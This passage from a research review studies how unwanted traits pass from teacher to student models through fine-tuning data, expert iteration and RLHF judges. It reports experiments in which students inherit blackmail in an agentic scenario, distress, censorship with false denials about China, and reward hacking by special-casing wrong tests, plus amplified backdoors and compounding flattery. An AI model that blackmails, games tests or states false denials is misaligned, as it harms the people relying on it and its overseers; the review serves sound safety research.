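The two hypotheses about personas draw on a theory that *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes in detail. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. According to this theory, each training example is evidence about the Assistant, and the student becomes more like the sort of character who would give the example's response to its prompt.

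Marks and colleagues use the theory to explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly inserts vulnerabilities is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. If the prompt asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer evidence of malice, and the model does not become broadly misaligned.

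The theory would explain why deletion fails for Gemini. Thousands of the remaining responses still fit a character that has Gemini's habits and also doubts the date. Replacing the responses to the date prompts makes the data better fit a character that resembles Gemini in most respects but accepts the date. The team considers the steady rise in date doubt under random mixing mild support for this explanation. But a student could also learn to treat dates as the most similar training examples do, without learning anything like a character, and the results so far don't show which explanation is right.

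Rosser and Lee tested filtering on Olmo itself in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a related project under the same supervisors. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with LoRA on about 25,000 examples from its SFT data. They chose seven behaviours that became more common after fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal and refusing harmful requests. To rank the data by likely influence on each behaviour, they used several attribution methods, including a judge that read every example. They then deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model.

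Filtering generally worked no better than deleting the same number of examples at random, except for refusal. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with words such as "feelings", yet deleting the 10% of examples ranked most influential did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours, though not refusal.

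Rosser and Lee suspect that the base model had already learned these behaviours as part of an assistant character, because a late phase of its pretraining included instructions and reasoning traces. Almost any SFT data might then bring out all of the behaviours together. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint before that phase, which fits this explanation. However, the assistant produced by their small training run gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo model. Their explanation also differs from the one for Gemini, where date doubt and blackmail depended on which model had written the SFT responses.

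The same filters worked when the unwanted behaviour had a narrow source. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Deleting half the data at random lowered this rate to 13.9%. Deleting the half selected by the judge removed 97.3% of the financial examples and lowered the rate to zero.

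## Transfer between open-weight models of different families

Outsiders cannot rerun the Gemini experiments, because Google does not release Gemini's base models. Arthur Conmy, working independently at the time, ran similar experiments in 2026 using only open-weight models. Each student came from a different family than its teacher, so the experiments also tested the safeguard of giving the student a different base model, which every explanation of the owl results supports.

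In *Hereditary Weights*, Conmy sampled 20,000 prompts in the same proportions as Olmo 3's SFT data and had a teacher with a known trait answer them. Conmy then trained a student on the answers with LoRA, in one pass at a high learning rate. For the first trait, generating the answers cost about $3 and training cost about $30, plus the fee for a commercial model to filter the data. Conmy published 77 sets of weights from the experiments, so other researchers can run new tests on the same students.

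### Negative emotion from Gemma to Qwen

The first teacher was Gemma 3 27B, which had expressed so much distress in the tests by Soligo and colleagues, and the student was the base model Qwen3.5-9B. Before training, a judge removed the 1,011 of 20,000 examples that showed any negative emotion, even 1 on a scale of 10. The student then took the same kind of test as Gemma, in which the tester keeps rejecting the model's answers. Its replies scored 0.68 on average, higher than those of a control student trained on Llama 3.1 70B's answers.

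The inherited trait was much weaker than the original. Most of the increase came from replies that scored 1 or 2, though one student trained on filtered data wrote "My mind is going around the drain."

Stricter filtering barely helped. Conmy ran the judge three times and removed every example flagged in any pass, which nearly doubled the deletions to 1,988. The average score fell only to 0.63, and the ranges across training runs overlapped. Of the 977 additional examples, 93% never scored above 2 in any pass, so the stricter filter mostly removed borderline cases. The student must have learned the rest from answers in which the judge detected no negative emotion.

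To test whether the student expressed distress because it had learned to think it was Gemma and behaved as it expected Gemma to, Conmy removed every response containing words such as "Google", "Gemma" or "DeepMind" and trained the student again. It stopped identifying itself as Gemma but expressed just as much distress. Qwen had also released the base model before *Gemma Needs Help* came out, so the student cannot have learned about Gemma's distress from that paper. The student may still associate this style of writing with a distressed character without giving the character a name.

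Longer replies could also have raised the scores, because the judge scores the most negative passage in each reply and a long reply has more passages. Conmy divided the total score by the number of characters written, and every student of Gemma still scored higher than the control.

### Blackmail in a larger student

Conmy tested blackmail with a version of Anthropic's scenario in which the model's instruction to serve American interests conflicts with its company's plans. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, chose blackmail almost every time. The student, Nemotron 3 Super, was a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model already trained for chat. It chose blackmail in 7 of 150 tests (4.7%) before training on Gemma's answers and in 116 of 450 (25.8%) afterward, with rates between 21% and 31% across the three training runs. Blackmail barely increased in tests without the goal conflict.

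Following Google DeepMind, Conmy then handled the 844 role-play prompts in two ways. Deleting them left the blackmail rate at 26.2%. Keeping them but replacing Gemma's answers with those of Qwen3.5-9B, which blackmailed in 2% of tests, cut the rate to 8.7%. The replacement changed 4.2% of the answers and removed about four-fifths of the increase. It also shows that fine-tuning alone did not cause most of the increase, since the run used the same prompts and the same number of examples.

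Blackmail did not transfer to two smaller students. The Qwen3.5-9B base model blackmailed in at most 1% of tests after training on Gemma's answers, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 1 of 30. Lack of ability is a convincing explanation for Llama's low rate, so the rate is not evidence that Llama would have declined to blackmail anyone. In one version of the test it wrote up to 80 emails in the names of all the characters, and in another about half its responses broke down into gibberish.

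The explanation is less convincing for Qwen. Conmy found that the Qwen and Nemotron students both used the email tool inconsistently and both engaged with the scenario. In one transcript, the Qwen student dismissed the emails about the affair as personal and only wrote to warn a colleague about the company's strategy. Nemotron sometimes considered using the affair as leverage, even when it decided not to. Nemotron also differed from Qwen in size and earlier chat training, and it had occasionally blackmailed from the start. The experiments do not separate these factors.

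### False statements about Chinese politics

The third teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which often refuses questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs or repeats the claims of Chinese state media. A judge rated it as actively lying about 44% of the time. The base version of Qwen already did some of this, so Conmy used the base model Llama 3.2 3B as the student. The test had 90 questions and measured the share of documented facts that the model actively denied.

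A Claude Haiku 4.5 filter checked all 20,000 examples for content sensitive in China and flagged only four. After training on the rest, the student denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% for Llama before fine-tuning. A student of another teacher would be a better control, because fine-tuning can itself make a small model assert more falsehoods. But the gap is large, and the student's false statements matched the teacher's.

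The data contained hardly any prompts about China, so replacing answers was not an option. Conmy instead wrote 660 new prompts on the subject and added them to the existing 20,000. When Qwen answered the new prompts, the student's rate of false denials rose to 48%. When Gemma 3 27B answered them honestly, the rate fell to about 5%, even though Qwen had still written the other 97% or so of the training data. This fix may leave related subjects unprotected, however, and Conmy compares such fixes to whack-a-mole.

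Another model, MiniMax M3, was unusually honest in English, but its censorship increased drastically when Conmy translated the questions into Chinese. Testing a student only in English could likewise miss an inherited trait.

### Cases where political views did not transfer

The American company CTGT reported what looks like the opposite result. It trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B using DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and found no censorship in the student. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, posted by the company's founder as cgorlla, describes a test with 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. The pairing separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss sensitive subjects. Four judges scored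 the answers from 0 to 100. On the main political questions, the teacher's scores within a pair differed by 45 points on average, while every student's gap was within 1 point of its original model's.

The founder attributes the result to the different starting weights of teacher and student. That can't fully explain it, because Conmy's Qwen teacher and Llama student also had different starting weights. The training data may matter more. CTGT's data covered only finance, and a passage a reader quoted from its write-up mentions just 176 on-policy examples and 181 SFT completions. Conmy used 20,000 answers to general prompts. OpenAI had also already post-trained CTGT's student, whereas Conmy's was a base model with no settled way of answering political questions.

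CTGT's result is still useful to a company that wants to distil a narrow skill. However, it covers a single pairing of models and does not establish why the censorship failed to transfer, as Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes. An earlier released model shows that a Llama base offers no general protection. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on reasoning generated by its R1 model, and *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports refusal patterns in the fine-tuned model that were consistent with censorship tuning. The training data, which DeepSeek has not published, may have included political answers that taught the refusals directly.

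A model can also pick up a more superficial trait from another model without adopting its stances. *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes training a post-trained 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 everyday answers from Claude Sonnet 4. The model identified itself as Claude in 40.3% of tests, compared with 4.0% after training on human-written answers. But on 20 sensitive questions about China, it kept Qwen's positions. In all five answers about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, whereas Claude described its status as contested.

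The name probably crossed between families because the student already associated it with a writing style. Pretraining data now include many conversations with chatbots, so a model can learn how Claude writes and that the writer is called Claude. After training on GPT-4o's answers, eight of nine base models became significantly more likely to call themselves GPT. The exception was Pythia, which was trained on the oldest data. Rewriting Claude's answers in broken "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of three models. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the original 66 percentage points remained, so the content of the answers also contributed. Models from different families have different weights but share much of their pretraining text, and a signal that relies on that text can pass between them.

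### Number lists across families

The owl experiments suggested that number lists would not pass traits to a student whose base model differed from its teacher's, but later work found weak transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran the most controlled test, using small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They gave teachers a favourite animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers under many settings, and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from unmodified models.

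In the table, "starting weights" means the random weights a model had before pretraining. Two models with the same starting weights can still have different weights after pretraining. The first column of figures shows the share of students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control did. The second shows the median increase, among those students, in the probability of naming the animal.

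| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
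| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Chance alone would rarely put more than 6% of students above every control, so transfer occurred in every row. It was usually tiny when the models differed, although the largest increase between Pythia and OLMo was 18.9 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, and a developer would probably not train for so long.

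Larger models show the same mixture of weak effects and exceptions. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer of an animal preference through numbers between different base models, but Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from Qwen to Nemotron, even when the training data consisted of ordinary answers. A skill the student lacks may be harder to pass on than a preference among words it already has.

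Trait transfer can become stronger as the fine-tuning dataset grows. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a prompt to assign a Qwen teacher the identity of one of five models, such as Claude or GPT. They then trained Gemma students on its output for an unrelated task, after removing all the models' names. In all five cases, the students came to rank the teacher's assigned identity above the alternatives. This took 20,000 examples for Qwen, 50,000 for Llama and Mistral, and 100,000 for Claude and GPT. The researchers compared these students with others trained on output from the same Qwen model without the identity prompt, which rules out Qwen's ordinary output as the cause. Animal and plant preferences transferred more weakly and less consistently, but their transfer also increased with more data.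 A small pilot run could therefore miss a trait that appears in the full run.

A different family offers much less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 and Pythia with OLMo. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher transmitted more of the preference than a teacher with the student's own base.

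Much of this transfer was not strictly subliminal. The researchers had removed mentions of bears from the text, but a teacher with a preference for bears still gives the word "bear" a higher probability at many positions, and the student can copy that directly. When they removed animal names from the loss, almost none of the preference transferred from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one. Filtering the text is not enough in on-policy distillation, because the teacher's probabilities can refer explicitly to a trait even when the text does not.

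### What a teacher from another family protects against

Using a teacher from another family usually reduces trait transfer from strong to weak when the sampled text has little meaning, such as number lists. It protects much less with ordinary answers, because any capable student can learn from their tone, judgements and what they leave out. Conmy's student models inherited all three traits from such answers, and the filters removed only what a judge could recognise.

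The signal in Conmy's data may therefore lie in subtle cues in meaning that the filters missed. Conmy mentions early follow-up work suggesting that general political content, not just content about China, may carry the censorship. Research on deliberate poisoning, covered in a later section, offers a similar explanation. Feng and colleagues report that Casademunt, Conmy and others traced transfer between families to such cues, which judges and people can often find by reading the data. For example, a teacher biased towards the United Kingdom might mention rain or fish and chips more often without ever naming the country. If this explanation is right, better filters could in principle remove the signal, but they would have to detect associations that nobody had thought to look for.

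A student from a different family is also useful for diagnosis, as in the owl experiments. But comparing it with a same-family student works only if both can show the trait, and Llama 3.2 3B could not in the blackmail test.

Using an outside teacher has drawbacks too. De la Fuente and Conmy report that fine-tuning on another model's outputs can damage a student's capabilities, and that mixing in harmless examples written by the student itself prevents most of the damage. A new teacher also brings new traits. Gemma 3 27B, which wrote the honest answers that corrected the Llama student's statements about China, had also passed its distress on to Qwen.

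## Expert iteration: training a model on its own selected answers

To avoid another model's traits, an experimenter can use expert iteration, in which a model trains repeatedly on the best of its own answers. The teacher and student then always share a base model, the condition under which a teacher's preference for owls passed to a student even through lists of numbers. But in expert iteration the teacher starts with no traits that the student lacks, so any new trait must come from another part of the loop.

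### From a board game to language models

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. They combined a fast neural network, the apprentice, with a slow search program, the expert, which simulates thousands of continuations before it picks a move. Each round has four steps:

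1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches for a strong move in each position.
3. A new apprentice, trained from scratch, learns to predict the expert's moves.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next search, which makes the expert stronger.

The guidance made a large difference. With a trained network to direct it, the search won 97% of its games against the unguided version.

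Most versions of expert iteration for language models replace the search with repeated sampling and a check. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J a few worked examples and had it reason through multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model got a question wrong, they told it the correct answer, asked for the reasoning again, and deleted the hint before training. Accuracy on the CommonsenseQA benchmark rose from 36.6% to 72.5%.

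*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler loop, ReST-EM, with Google's PaLM 2 models. In each round the model wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem and 64 to each programming problem, and an automatic check discarded the wrong ones. The training set included at most ten solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate it. The table compares these methods with ReST, the earlier method that Singh and colleagues adapted.

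| Method | Writer of the training data | Model that trains on it | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original expert iteration | Search guided by the latest network | A new network | Moves that the search prefers |
| STaR | Latest model, with hints after failures | The original model | Correct final answers |
| ReST | Latest model | The latest model | Scores above a threshold |
| ReST-EM | Latest model | The original model | Correct answers or passed tests |

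### What a restart removes

STaR and ReST-EM restart training from the original model in every round, mainly to prevent overfitting. Singh and colleagues compared this with continuing to train the latest model. The two approaches scored about the same on programming problems like those used in training, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark.

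A restart might also seem to clear out any traits that the model picked up in earlier rounds. Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights, $\theta_t$ for the weights after round $t$, and $D_t$ for that round's training data. The loop is then

$$D_t = \text{Select}(\text{answers from }\theta_{t-1}), \qquad \theta_t = \text{Train}(\theta_0, D_t).$$

The training step doesn't use the previous round's weights, but the previous round's model wrote every answer in $D_t$. If that model had become flattering, the original model can learn flattery again from its answers. Restarting from the original model does discard changes that left no trace in the answers, such as forgotten knowledge about subjects the prompts never cover. But because the two models share a base, the traces that pass on a trait may be ones no reader could recognise.

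Removing a trait that arose in round three therefore means discarding the data from that round and every later one, then generating new answers with a model from before the trait appeared. If the loop began with a warm start on a commercial chatbot's answers, restarting from the warm-started checkpoint keeps the chatbot's traits in the weights. Restarting from the raw base model removes them from the weights, but the warm-started model wrote the first round's answers, so training on those answers could bring the traits back.

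STaR and ReST-EM avoid this problem by putting a few worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on another model's answers. STaR used ten for CommonsenseQA, and an experimenter can check ten examples far more carefully than 10,000 chatbot answers. The method needs a base model that already has some ability. GPT-2 could not improve this way even on arithmetic.

### Where a new trait can enter

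A short calculation narrows down the possible sources of a new trait. Let $m_\theta(z\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $z$ to prompt $x$. Fine-tuning on $z$ moves the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log m_\theta(z\mid x)$. Averaged over the model's own answers, without any selection, this direction is

$$\sum_z m_\theta(z\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log m_\theta(z\mid x) = \sum_z \nabla_\theta m_\theta(z\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

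because the probabilities always add up to 1. Answers with a trait push the model towards it, answers without the trait push the model away, and on average the pushes cancel.

Now suppose that the selection step keeps answer $z$ with probability $a(z)$. The overall acceptance rate is $A_\theta = \sum_z m_\theta(z\mid x)\,a(z)$, and the average direction over the accepted answers is

$$\frac{1}{A_\theta}\sum_z a(z)\,\nabla_\theta m_\theta(z\mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta A_\theta}{A_\theta} = \nabla_\theta\log A_\theta.$$

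*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this result for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. On average, therefore, training only pushes the model to get more of its answers accepted, and does not directly favour a trait that has no effect on acceptance. Such a trait can still become more common as a side effect, because the same weights control many behaviours. For example, a change that helps with maths problems may also alter how the model comments on essays.

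If a new trait appears when selection favours neither the trait nor anything related to it, one of the calculation's assumptions must have failed. The first assumption is that the model in training wrote the answers. Seed data from another model break this assumption, and so does a restart, in which the original model trains on the latest model's answers. The average push is then no longer zero, even without selection, because the answers move the original model towards the latest one. To measure how much of the trait returns through the data alone, an experimenter can train the original model on a random sample of the final round's answers, taken before selection.

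The calculation also assumes that the model trains under the same prompt that it answered. If the experimenter adds an instruction while generating the answers and deletes it before training, the model learns to behave without the instruction as it behaved with it. The main owl experiment had this design, because the teacher was the student's own model with an extra system prompt. STaR's hints work the same way, and they also affect the reasoning, because a model that already has the answer can argue backwards from it. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that such hints produced many more solutions with the right answer but the wrong reasoning.

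Sampling settings can break the balance too. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely; Singh and colleagues used 0.7. Suppose a model chooses one of two words 60% of the time. At a temperature of 0.7, it writes that word 64% of the time. If the model learns to reproduce this rate and the loop repeats, the word reaches 92% after five rounds, even though no judge preferred it. A habit that starts in the minority shrinks in the same way.

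Finally, the pushes cancel only on average. A real training set is finite, so the model also learns chance patterns in that sample, especially if it trains on the same answers many times.

Checking only the final answer also leaves much of the response unchecked. In Zelikman and colleagues' arithmetic problems, an error in the working almost always made the answer wrong. On five-way multiple-choice questions, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, so poor reasoning often passed the check. For example, when asked where a small dog might bark after a squirrel ran home, the model explained that "Squirrels are not small dogs" and correctly chose the tree. The style of the reasoning also gradually drifted away from that of the worked examples when the researchers left those examples out of later rounds.

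### How a small preference compounds

Even a weak preference in the selection step can have a large effect over several rounds. Let $p$ be the share of answers that show a trait. If selection accepts answers with the trait at rate $a_T$ and other answers at rate $a_N$, the odds of the trait among the accepted answers are

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a_T}{a_N}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is Bayes' rule. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for a single action, in which the action's new probability is its old probability times its success rate, divided by the average success rate.

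Suppose a judge accepts 50% of flattering answers and 40% of the others. The odds of flattery grow by a factor of 1.25 each round, provided the model exactly reproduces the mixture it trains on. Starting from 5%, the share of flattering answers is 6.2% after one round, 14% after five and 33% after ten. Restarting from the original weights doesn't change these figures, because they depend only on the model reproducing the data. If the judge instead accepted 40% of flattering answers and 50% of the others, flattery would fall from 5% to 1.7% in five rounds.

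Such growth is easy to miss at first. An experimenter would need about 6,000 test answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 5% to 6.2% at the usual 5% significance level. About 170 would be enough to detect the rise to 14%. A null result after the first round is therefore weak evidence that the judge is neutral. Comparing the judge's acceptance rates for answers with and without the trait is more efficient, since a gap of 50% to 40% shows up in several hundred answers of each kind.

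Stricter selection makes flattery spread faster. If the judge's scores follow a bell curve and flattery adds a quarter of a standard deviation to an answer's score, a judge that accepts the top 40% of ordinary answers will accept 50% of flattering ones, as in the example. If the judge picks the best of sixteen answers to each prompt, the same bonus multiplies the odds of flattery by about 1.5 per round, and flattery rises from 5% to about 30% of answers in five rounds.

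Real loops will depart from these figures because a model usually learns only part of what is in its training data, acceptance rates can change as the trait spreads, and the trait may help on some prompts and hurt on others. But evidence from reinforcement learning, which also makes successful responses more likely, suggests that the growth can be very large. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning raised a planted behaviour's success rate from at most 0.2% after SFT to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, because the behaviour earned more reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common, which could replace rough estimates like those above.

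Running fewer rounds limits the compounding and may lower accuracy only slightly. On a set of competition maths problems, PaLM 2's largest model scored 41.9% after three rounds of ReST-EM and 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions per problem. If that 1.6-point loss is acceptable, using a single round avoids two more rounds in which the model's own habits feed back into its data. Any preference in the selection step still affects the data, but only once.

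### Honest answers that taught cheating

Traits can leak from a deleted prompt even when answers are selected accurately. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass it only by writing a special case for the wrong result, which the researchers counted as cheating.

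The researchers generated the answers under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. The model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, used a judge to select honest ones, then read many of these and removed two or three cheats the judge had missed. The final dataset had 146 examples, all with honest programs.

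One copy of GPT-4o-mini trained on these examples with the original system prompt, and it cheated less than before. Another copy trained on the same answers without the encouragement to cheat. On new problems of the same kind, this second copy cheated significantly more often than GPT-4o-mini had before this training, even though it had never trained on a dishonest program.

A likely explanation is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. It mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding "a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations" before writing a correct function. But most of the reasoning looked innocent. A reader asked for ten random examples, and the researchers judged seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

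Training on honest answers can increase cheating if the filter removes answers that cheat but keeps the way of thinking that leads to cheating. In a hypothetical example, a model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its answers and cheats in half of those, for an overall cheating rate of 5%. Training on the filtered data teaches it to think about the tests more often, in 50% of its answers, but to cheat less often when it does, in 20% of those. The overall cheating rate doubles to 10%.

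If this account is right, the same data should also reduce cheating in a model that already cheats a lot, since such a model has little left to learn about considering it. This matches what Azarbal and colleagues found when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had started at high rates. Every model cheated more after training without the encouraging prompt than after training with it. The researchers conclude that the effect is not purely subliminal, although it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where a subliminal component may have added to it. Their comparison is less clear than one between different model families, because OpenAI has not disclosed how its models are related.

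The evidence comes from a single programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. Several readers asked for a run on the programs alone, to show whether the reasoning is essential, and Azarbal agreed that this would be informative. The post also found that training on honest answers without the encouraging prompt produced nearly as much cheating as training on dishonest answers with it. Another reader objected that the dishonest answers are a weak baseline, because training on them under a prompt that requests them may mainly teach the model to follow the prompt. The researchers say that the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

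In expert iteration, it is safest to train the model under the same prompt that produced the answers. If the experimenter has to remove an instruction from that prompt before training, they should also train a control student on answers generated without the instruction and filtered the same way. Any difference between the two students then comes from the instruction.

Azarbal and colleagues call changing the prompt between generation and training "recontextualization". In principle, it can also work as a safeguard. An experimenter could generate answers under an instruction not to cheat, then train on them under a neutral prompt, or even one that permits cheating, similar to the inoculation prompts covered in a later section. By the argument above, this should make the model more honest. But the model would also learn everything else the instruction changed, perhaps including needless caution.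 If it trains on honest answers to a prompt that asks for cheating, it may also learn to ignore instructions more generally.

### Narrowing over many rounds

Sampling error can also accumulate. Suppose there is no selection, a share $p$ of the model's answers show a trait, and each round's training set contains $n$ answers. The share in the training set equals $p$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The next model learns the share in its training set, and the process repeats. The share drifts up and down until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays because no answers of the other kind remain to learn from. A trait that starts at 5% eventually reaches 100% in 5% of such loops and disappears in the rest.

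Xie and Hu (2026) give the general version of this result in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*: a language model that trains only on its own output eventually puts all its probability on one outcome. Model collapse is the broader term for the loss of quality and variety over generations of training on synthetic data, as common patterns become more common and rare ones disappear. Xie and Hu attribute it to sampling error, limits on what a model can represent, and imperfections in training.

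In a short loop with thousands of answers, sampling error is a minor source of new traits. With 10,000 answers and a trait at 5%, the standard deviation of the trait's rate is 0.2 percentage points after one round and about 0.7 after ten. The judge in the earlier example added 28 points over ten rounds. Sampling error matters more in small datasets. With 146 answers, the standard deviation is 1.8 points after the first round.

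Xie and Hu write that collapse typically appears within a few generations when there is too little fresh real data, is inevitable when there is none, and is generally considered irreversible. Expert iteration differs from the loops behind these conclusions because a correctness check brings in information from outside the model and a restart recovers the original weights. Singh and colleagues found no loss of useful variety in the largest PaLM 2 model. After ReST-EM, it was more likely than the original to solve a maths problem at least once in $K$ attempts, for every $K$ they tried. But performance on programming problems fell in the second round, probably because the model had overfitted to a training set of only 2,342 problems.

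The best-supported remedy is to keep original data in every round instead of replacing them with the model's latest output. This also limits a trait that selection favours, if the original data make up enough of the mixture. In the judge example, suppose 5% of the original answers are flattering. If original answers make up half of each training set, the share of flattering answers levels off at about 6.5%. If they make up only a tenth, it climbs to about 54%, because selection increases the trait faster than the original answers dilute it. If another model wrote the original data, mixing them in keeps reintroducing that model's traits, including unwanted ones.

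Researchers predicted much of this before there was good evidence for it. In a 2023 research agenda summarising work with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, Pope described a model that cleans up the training data for its successor. If the model is slightly biased against a group of people, it may find favourable texts about that group less plausible and delete more of them, which makes the successor more biased. Pope expected the same to happen with factual beliefs, political attitudes and writing style. Pope also warned that a store of old examples, which developers mix into new training data, can amplify a bias instead of limiting it when past selections influence which examples stay in the store. An experimenter who keeps original examples as a safeguard should therefore choose them once, before the first round, and not let later models decide which to keep.

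## RLHF: traits passed on through judges and preference data

In expert iteration, the student copies the answers that a judge accepts. In the usual form of RLHF, the student instead writes its own answers, and a judge or reward model influences it only by scoring or ranking them. A trait can still pass from judge to student, because the scores determine which of the student's habits training strengthens.

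### What the reward objective allows

Researchers call the model in training the policy, written $\pi$. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_0$ be the model at the start of training. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The best possible policy has a simple form:

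$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The penalty therefore limits but does not remove a trait that the judge favours. Suppose a judge adds a bonus $b$ to flattering answers and otherwise scores flattering and plain answers alike. At the optimum, the odds of flattery are the starting odds multiplied by $e^{b/\beta}$. If $b$ equals $\beta$, flattery rises from 5% of answers to 12.5%. Doubling $\beta$ while keeping $b$ fixed reduces the final share to 8%.

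An experimenter who reads the answers could notice a judge rewarding flattery, but would find it much harder to notice a judge passing on a trait unrelated to the text it scores.

### A judge that only scores lists

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tests whether this can happen. The student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27. The judge was a copy of the student's original model, made to prefer one animal by either a system prompt or fine-tuning on 400 preference questions. Each list's reward was its log-likelihood under the judge (the sum of the log-probabilities the judge gave to its tokens). Format rules kept the animals' names out of the lists.

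The training method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning. The student writes eight lists for each prompt, and the reward $r_i$ of each list becomes an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes lists with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Each run had 80 steps of 256 lists, with a KL penalty to the starting model.

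Reinforcement learning can shift a model's animal preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite, so Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair had the same starting weights and prompts, but one student's judge preferred elephants, for example, and the other's preferred tigers. For each student, they measured $B$, the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 test items. They defined transfer, $S$, as half the difference between the two students' changes in $B$.

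Two students, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals gave 48 combinations. In two of them, the student wrote too few valid lists to continue. Seventeen of the other 46 showed transfer in the judge's direction at a 5% false-discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the findings), and one more narrowly missed that threshold. Six of these 18 combinations used number lists. The shifts were small. In the largest, $S=0.082$, the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed by about 18% between the paired students.

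Kim and Choi then tested whether the difference between the judges caused the transfer. They scored every list with both judges and trained on the average of the two scores. In both combinations they tried, the transfer disappeared, although the students moved just as far from the starting model as before.

### Four stages at which transfer can fail

The researchers divide the process into emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour. Emission means that the judge's animal affects its scores, which happened in 45 of the 46 combinations. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. For number lists, the animal changed whether the judge favoured larger or smaller numbers. This bias largely remained when the researchers told the judge that it hated the animal, so it came mostly from having the animal's name in the prompt.

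Absorption means that the judge favours lists that also shift the student's own preference. To first order, one step changes $B$ by

$$\Delta B \approx \eta\sum_i A_i k_i, \qquad k_i = \nabla B\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y_i),$$

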